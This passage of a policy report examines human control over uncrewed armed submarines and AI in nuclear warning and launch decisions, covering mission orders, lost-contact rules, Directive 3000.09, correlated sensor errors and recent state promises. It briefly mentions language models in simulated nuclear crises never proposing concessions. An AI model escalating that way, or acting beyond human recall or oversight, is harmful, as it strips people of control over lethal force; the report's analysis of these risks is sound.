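Here ω is 2π times the frequency, μ is the magnetic permeability (about 4π × 10⁻⁷ henries per metre in water) and σ is the conductivity (about 4 siemens per metre in seawater). δ is about 1.8 metres at 20 kHz, which is in the band navies use to broadcast to submarines, and about 29 metres at 76 Hz, the frequency of a transmitter system the US Navy ran in Wisconsin and Michigan until 2004.

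A 20 kHz radio signal keeps only 0.4 percent of its amplitude after ten metres of seawater, while a 76 Hz signal still has 3 percent at 100 metres. Reaching ten times deeper requires a frequency 100 times lower, and lower frequencies carry less data. The 76 Hz system needed about 15 minutes to send three letters, enough to tell a submarine to come up for a longer message. Both kinds of transmitter also need antennas far too large for a submarine, so a submerged vessel can receive orders this way but cannot reply, and a commander who sends a recall does not know whether it has arrived.

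Sound carries much further than radio under water, but it travels at only about 1,500 metres per second, so a message takes about 67 seconds to cover 100 kilometres. A ship at 20 knots moves about 1.4 kilometres in the time it takes to send a question over that distance and receive an answer. If the link carries 100 bits per second, a one-megabyte sonar recording takes 22 hours to send. An enemy may also detect the transmission with hydrophones and locate the vessel.

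An uncrewed submarine can raise a mast to communicate by satellite, but radar, cameras and radio direction finders can then detect it. If it comes up for ten minutes every 12 hours, it is out of satellite contact nearly 99 percent of the time, and its latest instructions may be almost 12 hours old. A ship at 20 knots covers 240 nautical miles in 12 hours. A cable would avoid the delay but tie the submarine to a ship or a shore station.

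A commander can therefore supervise the vessel continuously only by giving up its stealth or most of its range. Crewed submarines have the same problem, but they carry a captain who can respond to events. Before an uncrewed submarine departs, somebody has to make most of the decisions a captain would make on patrol.

### Surveillance, mines and torpedoes

The danger of losing contact with an uncrewed submarine depends on the vessel's job. A surveillance vessel that goes wrong may collide with something, enter another state's waters or fall into an enemy's hands, but it carries no weapon that could sink a ship. Britain's large uncrewed submarine, Excalibur, is a 12-metre test vessel that the Royal Navy named in May 2025. In an exercise that summer, operators in Australia directed it in British waters, about 10,000 miles away. Satellites and cables can carry an order nearly all that distance,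 so the exercise is weak evidence that operators could control a vessel that stays deep.

The US Navy planned the Orca, an uncrewed submarine built by Boeing, mainly to lay mines. It is about 26 metres long with its payload section. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2022 that the project was at least three years late and 64 percent over its original cost estimate, and Boeing delivered the first test vessel in December 2023. China displayed large uncrewed submarines at a parade in Beijing in September 2025, though this did not establish whether crews ashore had learned to operate them. Outside analysts think one of them, labelled AJX002, can lay mines.

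A mine-layer determines where the mines go, and each mine later goes off against whatever ship triggers it. Mines and torpedoes are also less distinct than they sound. The Navy intended Orca to carry Hammerhead, a seabed mine that launches a torpedo from a capsule when its sensors recognise a target.

Australia has gone furthest in buying these vessels in quantity. In September 2025 it ordered dozens of Ghost Sharks from Anduril for A$1.7 billion over five years, with the first due to enter service in early 2026. The government said they would be used for surveillance, reconnaissance and strike, but did not say who would approve a shot. A vessel that fires torpedoes while out of contact needs the most authority in advance, because it has to match a target to its orders and attack when nobody can stop it. Russia's nuclear-armed Poseidon would be the extreme case. Just Security's *The Pentagon's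 Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) found no reports that the United States had deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon of any kind, but also no direct Pentagon denial.

### One mission order

Suppose a navy sends an uncrewed submarine to watch a strait and, if it finds them, to sink two enemy frigates. The order might look like this:

| Part | Instruction |
|---|---|
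| Area | A box of 40 by 20 nautical miles, with a fixed route there and back |
| Time limit | Nine days at sea; attacks only from day three to day seven |
| Target class | Two named frigates, recognised by recordings of their propellers |
| Permitted acts | Listen, photograph, and fire at most two torpedoes |
| Lost contact | Come up every 12 hours; no attack if the last valid message is over 24 hours old; return after 72 hours |
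| Recall | A coded signal cancels the attack and sends the vessel to its recovery point |

The vessel can obey the time limit most reliably, because it needs only a clock. Staying inside the permitted area is harder, since satellite navigation does not work under water and the vessel has to estimate its position from its speed and heading. If the error grows by 0.5 percent of the distance travelled, after 200 nautical miles the vessel may be a nautical mile outside the area even though its estimated position is inside. To allow for this error, a careful officer would make the permitted area smaller than the area in which an attack is acceptable.

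The target line in the order determines whether the operator or the vessel chooses the target. Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current version of Directive 3000.09, an operator can select a particular flotilla as a target group, but a general class or type of ship is too broad. If the order named "any frigate of this type", the vessel would select the target itself and would count as an autonomous weapon under the directive. However, a propeller recording may not be enough to identify a particular ship, because two ships of the same class can sound alike and repairs can change a ship's sound.

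The list of permitted acts also has to cover accidents. If a fishing net traps the vessel, for example, the order should state whether it may cut the net, surface and call for help, or destroy its own data.

When an uncrewed submarine loses contact, its commander faces the always/never problem again. If its authority to fire expires soon after the last message, ships whose status has since changed are protected, but an enemy can disarm the submarine by jamming the link for a day. If the authority never expires, a jammed submarine stays armed under an old order. An officer should choose between these risks rather than leave the choice to a programmer setting a default value.

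A recall order must be genuine and must reach the vessel. A digital signature helps the vessel reject forgeries, and repeating the broadcast makes reception more likely. If each broadcast has an independent 70 percent chance of getting through, three broadcasts raise the chance that at least one does to about 97 percent. The chance is lower if one cause can block all three, such as the vessel being too deep to receive them.

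### The "ethical control" method

*Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) sets out a method for checking such orders. Brutzman and Blais worked at the Naval Postgraduate School, a US Navy university, and Wu at Raytheon, the missile maker that paid for the research. Planners write the order in a defined vocabulary that officers can read and software can process. Software checks the order for contradictions, and the planners then run it in a simulation. They repeat the process until the order is ready.

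*Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems using Formal Mission Ontologies for Undersea Warfare*, a talk by Brutzman (2020), includes a sample mission that shows how readable such an order can be. A vessel searches area A. If the search succeeds, it samples the water there before searching area B; if the search fails, it goes straight to B. If the sampling fails, it heads for its recovery position at once. After B, whatever the result, it goes to a meeting point in area C and then to the recovery position. If it cannot reach that position, it aborts. Each goal specifies the next step after success and after failure, so an officer can follow every path before departure. Brutzman's test is whether the officer could give the same order to a human team, and an order that the officer cannot fully understand needs rewriting.

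One of the method's formal rules requires each mission to start with exactly one goal. Another forbids a vehicle from taking on a mission unless it can identify every constraint on that mission. The second rule may be the most important one for a weapon, but the logic that expresses most of the rules cannot express it, so people have to enforce it in some other way.

Brutzman and colleagues worked through four scenarios of increasing difficulty: recovering a sailor who has fallen overboard, tracking a lifeboat, fighting pirates, and responding when an enemy makes a hospital ship emit a warship's signals. In the last scenario, a swarm of robots attacks the hospital ship or another protected vessel if it reacts immediately, which the report calls a war crime. Slower tactics, with ethical constraints on the robots, prevent this mistake. In such deceptive settings, a person has to confirm what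 the target is and authorise lethal force.

That safeguard depends on contact with a person. A submarine in the same position must hold fire or come up to ask. Brutzman and colleagues nevertheless conclude that well-defined orders and secure messages can let people keep control over long distances and periods, even where an enemy disrupts communications. Secure messages let the vessel authenticate what it receives, but they do not help if nothing arrives.

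### A target that changes status

The two frigates are a harder case. Suppose the submarine receives its last message at six in the morning. At nine, one frigate surrenders to a warship from the submarine's own side. At three in the afternoon, the submarine identifies that frigate inside the box by the sound of its propeller.

The order still permits an attack. The date, place and target are right, the last message is nine hours old, and the order contains no contradiction. Simulation would not have revealed the problem either, unless somebody had thought to include a surrender. If the submarine fires, it will do exactly what a competent officer approved and attack a ship that the law of war protects.

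The officer could add a constraint against attacking any ship that has surrendered. The software would accept it because it is consistent with the rest of the order. But a frigate may surrender by hauling down its flag or by radio, and a submerged vessel's sonar can detect neither. Under the rule in Brutzman's talk, a vehicle that cannot identify a constraint cannot perform the mission, so the method should reject the order. Applied strictly, the rule would block most independent attacks on warships, since the ban on attacking those who surrender applies to all such attacks. That result is defensible, but much more restrictive than the general conclusion that human control remains possible.

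A commander who still wants the attack has to use something the vessel can measure instead, such as the age of the last message. Suppose the chance that a target's status changes is 2 percent a day. The risk is then about 1 percent after 12 hours and about 13 percent after seven days. The order's 24-hour limit would not have saved the surrendered frigate, but a six-hour limit would have. A surrender or ceasefire may come without notice, but under the Second Geneva Convention, a state must give notice of a hospital ship ten days before using it. A submarine on a nine-day mission can therefore carry a complete list of the hospital ships that have been properly notified.

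*Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (Fasano and Silva, 2026) proposes that navies write down "negative requirements", things a vehicle must never do under any conditions. A separate software component would enforce these limits, so that engineers could update the vehicle's planning software without loosening them. Engineers would test every update against the same limits. Fasano is a naval officer who advises on undersea warfare, and Silva has been chief engineer for a class of US attack submarines.

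This would work well for the age of a message, because the component needs only a clock and a record of valid signals. It would work less well for surrender, because the component, like the program that checks a staff agent's orders, can apply a limit only to information it has. Fasano and Silva based their framework on published literature and cases and did not test it on a vessel. They also found that defence procurement has no structured process for developing and testing such prohibitions, so a navy that wanted them would have to create that process.

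### Whether an order given in advance is enough

In *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain* (2024), Albrecht, Braun and colleagues argued that meaningful human control is unworkable in some maritime uses. For control to be meaningful, they wrote, a person must be significantly involved in the decisions and have the expertise to judge them. Operating underwater makes the first requirement hard to meet. They also argued that requiring human involvement conflicts with the reason navies and companies use highly autonomous systems, which is to remove people from a task.

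They distinguish monitoring a machine from "human-in-command", where a person decides only when and how to use it. Monitoring may be enough in less sensitive settings, but they consider human-in-command incompatible with meaningful control because nobody controls the machine's individual decisions after deployment. By this standard, the officer who signed the frigate order was in command of the submarine but did not meaningfully control its attack.

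Albrecht and colleagues' argument partly supports dropping the requirement for meaningful control in some civilian uses. If a self-driving vehicle were demonstrably safe, for example, they think other safeguards could take over. They reach the opposite conclusion where it matters most that someone can answer for harm. They see meaningful control as the only solution so far to "responsibility gaps", cases in which a machine causes harm and no person can fairly bear the blame. If a weapon cannot be under such control, they argue that its highly autonomous use is unjustifiable and that people should use decision support or work alongside the AI instead.

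The disagreement with Brutzman and colleagues is about whether a person can control an attack by specifying it in advance. Ordinary weapons suggest that this is sometimes possible. A torpedo may run for 20 minutes after launch, and nobody can call it back if its guidance wire breaks, yet few people would deny that the captain decided to sink the ship. An uncrewed submarine runs for days rather than minutes, and it also has to search for its target. If it is ordered to sink one named ship within the hour, the machine has little to decide, but if it is ordered to sink any warship in a sea area over the next month, it has to decide nearly everything, including when circumstances have changed enough to hold fire.

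Albrecht and colleagues' distinction between control and command is probably too sharp for short, narrow orders, but it is convincing for the long patrols that make uncrewed submarines attractive to navies. Hepworth and colleagues would answer that a commander can rely on a machine within set limits, but the surrendered frigate was within every limit the commander had set.

### The lost-communications clause

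The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the first version of Directive 3000.09, had a clause covering lost contact with uncrewed vehicles carrying semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that a person has selected. "In the event of degraded or lost communications", such a weapon was not to select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. Under this clause, the submarine could have attacked either of its two frigates after losing contact, but not a third. The clause did not cover a selected target that had since surrendered.

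The 2023 version dropped the clause but still requires a weapon to complete an engagement within a period, an area and other limits consistent with the commander's intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. A submerged vessel must therefore break off the engagement or come up to contact an operator.

Under the 2012 text, a weapon that chose new targets after losing contact fell outside the normal approval process and needed permission from senior officials. It still needs that permission after the deletion, because it counts as autonomous and no exemption covers a torpedo attack of this sort. But designers now have to work this out from definitions, because the direct instruction about lost contact is gone.

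The newer text is stricter in one respect. Scharre (2023) notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the 2012 version limited weapons only in time, while the 2023 version also limits them by area. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original, reads the new wording as ruling out autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. But the directive sets no maximum for either, so a commander could still choose an area of thousands of square miles and a period of several months.

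Scharre also points out that supervised autonomous weapons are newly exempt from senior review when they defend uncrewed vessels against objects such as missiles or drones. The exemption should not cover a submarine that is out of contact, because the directive defines a supervised weapon as one designed so that operators can intervene and stop an engagement.

Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the new text removed several references to "control", including one to losing control of a system to unauthorised parties. An unnamed Pentagon official said at a briefing that the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgment. With an uncrewed submarine, an officer can exercise judgment over an attack before departure and have no control over it a week later. A rule that requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment" is easier for a navy to meet under water than one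 that requires control, but it protects less against events after the last message.

Much of what uncrewed submarines do falls outside the directive, which excludes mines and unarmed platforms such as surveillance vessels. The exclusion for mines apparently covers Hammerhead, as long as the Navy classes it as a mine, even though it fires a torpedo at a ship that no person selected. The Hague Convention of 1907 on naval mines does address loss of control. It prohibits unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them.

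In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. Just Security recommended that the new text cover target groups that break up. In its example, a brigade sends drones against a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for the tanks one by one. A flotilla has far longer to scatter before a slow submarine reaches it, so the same gap would matter more at sea. As far as public reporting shows, the Pentagon had not issued a revised text by early October 2026.

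### Who commands a vessel with no one aboard

A more basic difficulty is whether an uncrewed submarine counts as a warship under the law of the sea. Article 29 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces, carries external marks of its nationality, is commanded by a commissioned officer whose name appears in the service list, and has a crew under regular armed forces discipline. An uncrewed submarine can easily meet the first two requirements, but the requirements for a commander and a crew are harder to meet.

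Warship status matters most in war, because the traditional view is that only warships may carry out attacks at sea. In peacetime, a government ship on non-commercial service is also immune from other states' jurisdiction, so an uncrewed submarine has less need of warship status, though it is debatable whether a small underwater vehicle counts as a ship. In December 2016 a Chinese navy crew took an American underwater glider from the sea off the Philippines. The United States claimed immunity for the device, and China returned it five days later without settling the legal question.

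Those who think uncrewed vessels can be warships point out that Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea does not explicitly require the commander to be on board. On their reading, an officer ashore could command the vessel, and a disciplined staff there could be its crew. This is plausible for a surface vessel that the staff steer by satellite, but weaker for a submarine at a depth of 200 metres. The officer still has legal authority over the submarine, but the convention also requires a crew, and people who cannot observe or influence the vessel for 12 hours are hardly crewing it.

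Another approach is to treat the submarine as equipment belonging to the warship that launched it, like a torpedo, so that the ship's captain commands the attack. This suits a small vehicle that leaves through a torpedo tube and returns the same day. Orca is too large for a torpedo tube and starts from a pier, so it may have no launching ship.

Several people have a claim to command an uncrewed submarine beyond the reach of orders. A squadron commander decides to send it, a planning officer writes the order, and a watch officer sends the messages and may be the only person who could recall it. The builder's employees, who are not under military discipline, may prepare the software. After a wrongful attack, each could point to a part of the decision that someone else made. A navy could prevent some of this by appointing one named officer to each vessel, with authority to change its mission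 order and to refuse to send it out. Before departure, that officer would have to accept responsibility for whatever the vessel did after its last message.

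## Nuclear launch authority and AI in warning and advice

Only the president may order the use of American nuclear weapons, so US practice already settles who answers for a launch, whereas a navy still has to decide which officer will answer for an attack by an uncrewed submarine. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) traces this sole authority to the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. He may ask military advisers for their views, but they must then transmit and carry out his order. An earlier edition, *Defense Primer* (2020), states that he does not need the agreement of his advisers or of Congress. General John Hyten, when he commanded US nuclear forces, described his job as giving advice.

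Sole authority makes it clear who is responsible for a launch, but it also leaves the decision to someone who cannot check the facts himself. A president learns of an attack through a network of 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space, by one estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on nuclear communications. The network collects information about threats, delivers it to the president along with advice on how to respond, and carries his order to the forces. AI could change how all of this is done without changing his legal authority.

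### From warning to launch

A missile fired from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. No government publishes a full timetable for the response, and most of the times below come from Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who later campaigned against rapid launch. The six-minute figure for the decision comes from Ronald Reagan's memoirs.

| Step | What happens | Approximate time | Possible use of AI |
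|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Satellites detect the heat of the missile's engine, and radars later pick up the missile | A minute for satellites, several more for radars | Telling missiles from sunlight, fires and space launches |
| Assessment | Crews in Colorado judge whether the alarm is real | Three minutes for a first judgment | Combining sensor data with intelligence |
| Conference | The president joins a call with the defense secretary and senior officers, who brief him on his options | As little as 30 seconds for the briefing | Drafting and comparing options |
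| Decision | The president orders a strike or waits | Six minutes | Summarising the advice |
| Authentication | The president proves his identity with a code from a card he carries | Seconds, if he has the card | Protecting and routing messages |
| Launch | Crews check the codes in the order and fire | Five minutes after the decision for land-based missiles, 15 for submarines | Adjusting targets and flight plans |

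If detection takes one minute, assessment three and a launch from land five, a president who wants to fire his land-based missiles before the attack arrives has at most 21 of the 30 minutes to decide. Staff have to find and brief him within that time, and he may want to wait for the radars. A missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive in about 12 minutes, which would leave him about three.

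Authentication codes show only that a launch order came from the president, so they protect against an impostor but not against a false warning. The crews who fire the missiles don't see the evidence behind the order and have no time to ask for it.

Little is public about which of these uses of AI are already in service. The U.S. Congress encouraged several of them in its defence act for fiscal 2025 (*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*), saying that AI could strengthen the security of strategic communications and early-warning networks and make planning more efficient. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute sees signs that both the United States and China are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

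AI in warning affects whether the president believes the country is under attack, and AI in planning would affect which options he sees. In the simulated nuclear crises described earlier, language models' proposals never included a concession, and a president with six minutes to decide is unlikely to think of an option missing from his briefing.

### How much one alarm proves

Suppose that the chance of an attack in some short period is 1 in 100,000. A sensor detects 99 percent of real attacks and gives a false alarm in one quiet period out of 10,000. When it sounds, the chance that an attack is under way is

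(0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.0001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.09

or about 9 percent. Most people expect a far higher number from a sensor this good. But attacks are so rare that, over a million periods, the sensor would report about ten real ones and 100 false ones.

The starting figure makes the alarm look more credible than it should, because if the period is an hour, it implies a nuclear attack about every 11 years. In a crisis, however, an attack is more likely even before an alarm. If the prior chance rises to 1 in 1,000, the same alarm implies a 91 percent chance of attack, so a false alarm is most dangerous when leaders already expect an attack.

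The usual protection is a second sensor that works on a different physical principle, such as a radar to confirm an infrared satellite's warning. If the two sensors' errors are independent, both would give a false alarm in only one period out of 100 million. The chance that an attack is real would then rise from 9 percent after the first alarm to about 99.9 percent if the second sensor also sounds.

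That result depends on the two sensors making errors independently. If both send their data through the same AI model to decide what counts as a missile, an unusual pattern that causes the model to report a missile by mistake on one channel may do the same on the other. The second column below shows how the chance of a real attack when both sensors sound an alarm changes with the share of the first sensor's false alarms that the second repeats.

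| Share of false alarms repeated by the second sensor | Chance of a real attack when both sound |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (independent) | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% |
| 1 in 10 | 50% |
| 1 in 2 | 16% |
| All | 9% |

In the last row, the second alarm provides no additional evidence of an attack. The president would still hear that a satellite and a radar had both indicated one, and the officers briefing him might sincerely call the attack confirmed.

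A more accurate model does not necessarily reduce false double alarms. Suppose AI cuts each sensor's false alarms tenfold, to one in 100,000 periods, but one in ten of those false alarms now appears on both sensors. False double alarms would then rise from one in 100 million periods to one in a million, even though testing each sensor separately would show only improvement.

This kind of failure is older than AI. In November 1979 a training scenario got into the live American warning computers, and displays in Colorado, at the Pentagon and at the bomber headquarters in Nebraska all showed a massive Soviet attack. The displays matched because they drew on the same source. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing. The officers could correct the error because the stations still had their own data and people who could interpret it. A system that automatically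 combined all the data before anyone saw it would make such a check harder, unless its designers kept the separate readings available.

### What Petrov's decision proves

The best-known false alarm came four years later, on 26 September 1983, when Oko, the Soviet satellite warning system, reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, refused to report it as a confirmed attack. According to the usual account, given in Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* (2026), he reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as launches.

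Petrov had no authority to launch anything. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, has argued that a satellite alarm alone would probably not have led to a launch, because senior officers would have looked for other evidence, including from ground radars. The radars would have shown nothing. Nobody can rule out that frightened leaders would have acted anyway during one of the tensest years of the Cold War, so Petrov may have mattered a great deal. It is much less certain that he alone prevented a nuclear war that a machine would have started, though people often tell the story that way. Petrov encouraged that reading when he told the BBC that nobody would have contradicted him if he had reported an attack.

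He considered how a country would probably begin a nuclear war, which the sensor did not take into account. If only 1 percent of real attacks would start with so few missiles, but half of false alarms would look like that, the 9 percent chance of a real attack calculated earlier falls to about 0.2 percent. Software could make the same adjustment if someone had programmed it to. The rule can fail in either direction, however. It would not have exposed the false alarm of 1979, which showed a massive attack, and it might lead an officer to dismiss a real but small strike aimed at the leadership.

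Petrov later said that he had been far from sure. His one correct decision does not show how often other officers would decide correctly.

### AI in warning, for and against

In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) returned to their 2024 argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks. Much of the case for using AI in warning is that it could prevent ordinary mistakes. A model trained on years of satellite images might have recognised the sunlight that caused Oko's false alarm. Software doesn't get tired, and it can compare an alarm with far more data than a crew could read in three minutes. If it shortened the assessment to one minute, the president would have two more minutes to decide. With the invented figures above, cutting a single sensor's false-alarm rate tenfold would raise the chance that its alarm is real from 9 percent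 to about 50 percent.

The main objection is that nobody can test such a system on the event it is meant to detect. To show with 95 percent confidence that it catches 99 percent of attacks, testers would need about 300 real attacks without a miss, and no such attack has ever happened. Engineers can test well whether a sensor recognises a launch, because missile tests and space launches provide real examples of engine heat and flight paths. To test whether software can tell an attack from an accident, an exercise or a deliberate deception, they have to rely on simulations, which are a much weaker test because they reflect what their designers expect an attack to look like.

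An enemy could also feed a warning system false data, either to trigger an alarm or to make officers distrust the system. The experiments on automation bias had mixed results on whether people would resist a wrong assessment, but none tested an officer who had three minutes to assess a possible nuclear attack.

The extra minutes from faster software help only if the president gets them, and a military command could instead use the software to promise a faster launch. The minutes also matter mainly to a state that plans to fire before an attack arrives. A state confident that its forces will survive can wait for radar to confirm the attack, or even for the first explosion.

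AI therefore seems easiest to justify where it adds evidence, for example when a separate model checks whether an infrared signal has a natural cause, and hardest where it merges all the evidence into a single probability of attack. A president who receives only that figure cannot tell whether it comes from four independent sources or from four uses of the same model.

### If the leader is dead or out of reach

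Under sole authority, an enemy might hope to prevent retaliation by killing one person. In the United States, the president's powers pass to the vice-president and then to others in a legal order of succession, but a successor still has to be found, briefed and connected to the forces. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower also gave some senior commanders advance permission, known as pre-delegation, to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him. The commander would judge whether the conditions applied.

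Britain has an unusual arrangement for nuclear launch decisions if its government is destroyed. Each new prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for each of the country's missile submarines, and each crew locks its letter in a safe. The captain opens it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British government and that no lawful superior remains. According to former officials, the possible instructions include retaliating, holding fire, joining an ally's command and using the captain's own judgment. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread.

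A letter of last resort fixes the political decision in advance, but the crew has to decide whether it applies. Radio silence alone is weak evidence that it does, because radio hardly penetrates seawater and an antenna can fail. The officers reportedly check several signs, including whether BBC radio is still broadcasting. Programmers could turn these signs into rules, but a program following them might mistake a damaged receiver and a coincidental power cut for the end of the British state. The crew can change depth, try other equipment, argue with each other and wait for weeks before deciding.

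British submarine crews can fire without a code from ashore, so preventing an unauthorized launch depends largely on the officers and their procedures. American crews have needed an outside code since the 1990s. Compared with the American arrangement, the British one puts more weight on ensuring that crews can always launch when ordered and less on ensuring that they never launch without authorization.

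Crewed missile submarines also reduce the pressure on everyone else to act quickly. An enemy that cannot find them cannot prevent retaliation by striking first, so a leader who doubts an alarm can wait without losing the ability to respond. This reduces the danger of a false alarm more than any likely improvement in warning software would. If AI helped navies find submerged submarines, this benefit would shrink, even if no warning system used AI.

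According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), which draws on former Soviet officers and designers, the Soviet Union's Perimeter system entered service in 1985. In a crisis, the leadership could switch it on in advance. It then monitored for signs of nuclear explosions, such as light, radiation and ground shocks, and checked whether its links to the military leadership still worked. If it detected explosions and the links had failed, authority passed to a few officers in a deep bunker, who could launch special rockets that would fly over the country and transmit firing orders to the remaining missiles.

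Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version, but the leadership apparently rejected it. Russian officers have said that Perimeter still exists, but its present design is secret, and there is no good public evidence that it uses modern AI. In the version Hoffman describes, a human made the decision only in a narrow sense. The machine determined that the conditions for launch had been met, and officers with no contact with their superiors had little means of checking this. They also knew what the state expected them to do. They would hardly have had what this report earlier said a real decision requires, including independent information and freedom to refuse.

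Some former Soviet officers defended Perimeter as a way to prevent a mistaken launch, because a leader who knew that retaliation would follow his death had less reason to fire on a doubtful warning. This is a serious argument and resembles the one for submarines. But a submarine crew can wait, whereas Perimeter had to act before further strikes destroyed the missiles, so people would have had little time to discover a sensor error.

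Governments may also want less human control because it frightens an opponent. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. An opponent may doubt that a leader would start a nuclear war, but a leader who hands the launch decision to a machine can no longer back down. In earlier survey experiments, they found that British members of parliament and members of the public considered automated nuclear threats more credible. A government in a crisis may react differently from survey respondents, but the finding suggests why a promise of human control might not last, since a state that kept it would give up a threat that could work.

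Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-powered and nuclear-armed underwater drone, could reach its target days after a person orders its launch. Putin revealed it in 2018 and announced a test in October 2025. Reports give it a range of about 10,000 kilometres, which would take four and a half days to cover at 50 knots. A ballistic missile lands half an hour after a president orders its launch, but an order to launch Poseidon might take effect after a ceasefire, or after the death of the person who gave it. The vessel would also have to receive and verify any recall under water. Russia has not published how Poseidon's orders would work, and it might keep the vessels close to their targets or accept that a launch is final. Either arrangement would fit a promise that a person decides on nuclear use, as long as a person gave the original order.

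### Promises of human control

Nuclear states began to make promises about AI and nuclear weapons in 2022. In a paper for the conference that reviews the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, the United States, Britain and France said they would keep humans in control of, and involved in, "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. That year's US nuclear review called for a human in the loop for such actions, and Britain promised human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times.

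"Informing" is the most important word in the joint promise because it extends the promise to warning and advice. But the three governments did not define which actions are critical. A program that removes suspected reflections from a satellite feed might count as routine data cleaning, even though it could hide a real missile or let a false alarm through.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their wording was narrower than the 2022 statement because it covered the decision but not the information behind it. It was still a significant step for China, which had not joined the earlier statement.

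Congress put a related principle into law the following month. Under section 1638, AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including how forces validate communications from commanders and the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) described this as the policy that Biden and Xi had agreed on. But the Lima understanding concerns who decides, while section 1638 protects the human steps that follow a president's decision. The section does not require human involvement in warning, which it lists among the promising uses of AI.

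The provision is also a statement of policy, with no penalty and no ban on spending. A bill introduced in 2023 would have barred federal money for any system that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but Congress never passed it.

The broadest text is a United Nations General Assembly resolution that Mexico proposed in 2025. The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) records its demand that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. The demand covers whole systems, including warning, as well as the decision to fire. The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. But General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, and no nuclear-armed state voted for this one, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026).

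The United States and Russia both voted against the resolution. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* links the American vote to the Trump administration's wider resistance to international controls on AI. On a companion resolution about military AI in general, the US delegation warned of "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology. The American vote therefore shows that a government can support human control in its own policy while refusing to let others define it. It is not good evidence that Washington wants machines to launch nuclear weapons.

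### The talks of 2026

The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, New START, expired in February 2026. Talks about AI advanced that year, mainly between the United States and China. In September, Trump and Xi agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. After they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

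This would be wider than the Lima understanding, because it extends beyond nuclear weapons, but it is also vaguer. Bessent first spoke of any military decision and then of major operations, a limit that would leave out most of what armed forces do. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control", since an officer who clicks to confirm a program's choice is involved in it. China's official account was even more general. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

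On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin jointly declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The full text, reproduced in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI, so Russia made no commitment on AI by joining it. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* (2026) points out that the declaration sets no deadline or format for the talks.

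### What the promises leave open

Suppose one AI model processes both the satellite and radar data in a warning system and reports an attack on both channels. An officer with three minutes to decide sees two matching alarms and confirms them. The president hears that the attack is 99.9 percent certain and orders a launch, and two more officers turn their keys. If the model makes the same mistakes on both channels, the actual probability of an attack is about 9 percent.

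Humans confirmed the warning, made the decision and carried it out. This would satisfy the Lima understanding and Bessent's description of the Shenzhen one. It would probably satisfy section 1638, and a government could argue that it met the 2022 promises. The UN resolution is the best basis for an objection because it demands oversight of the systems themselves, but it does not define oversight either.

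Governments could also disagree about when and how a human must decide. A promise that a human decides does not specify how many minutes that person must have, whether they may see the original sensor data, or whether somebody must be able to recall the weapon. These texts also leave open whether a letter written years earlier, or a system switched on before a crisis, counts as a human decision. Britain would presumably say that a letter does, and Russia could then say the same of Perimeter.

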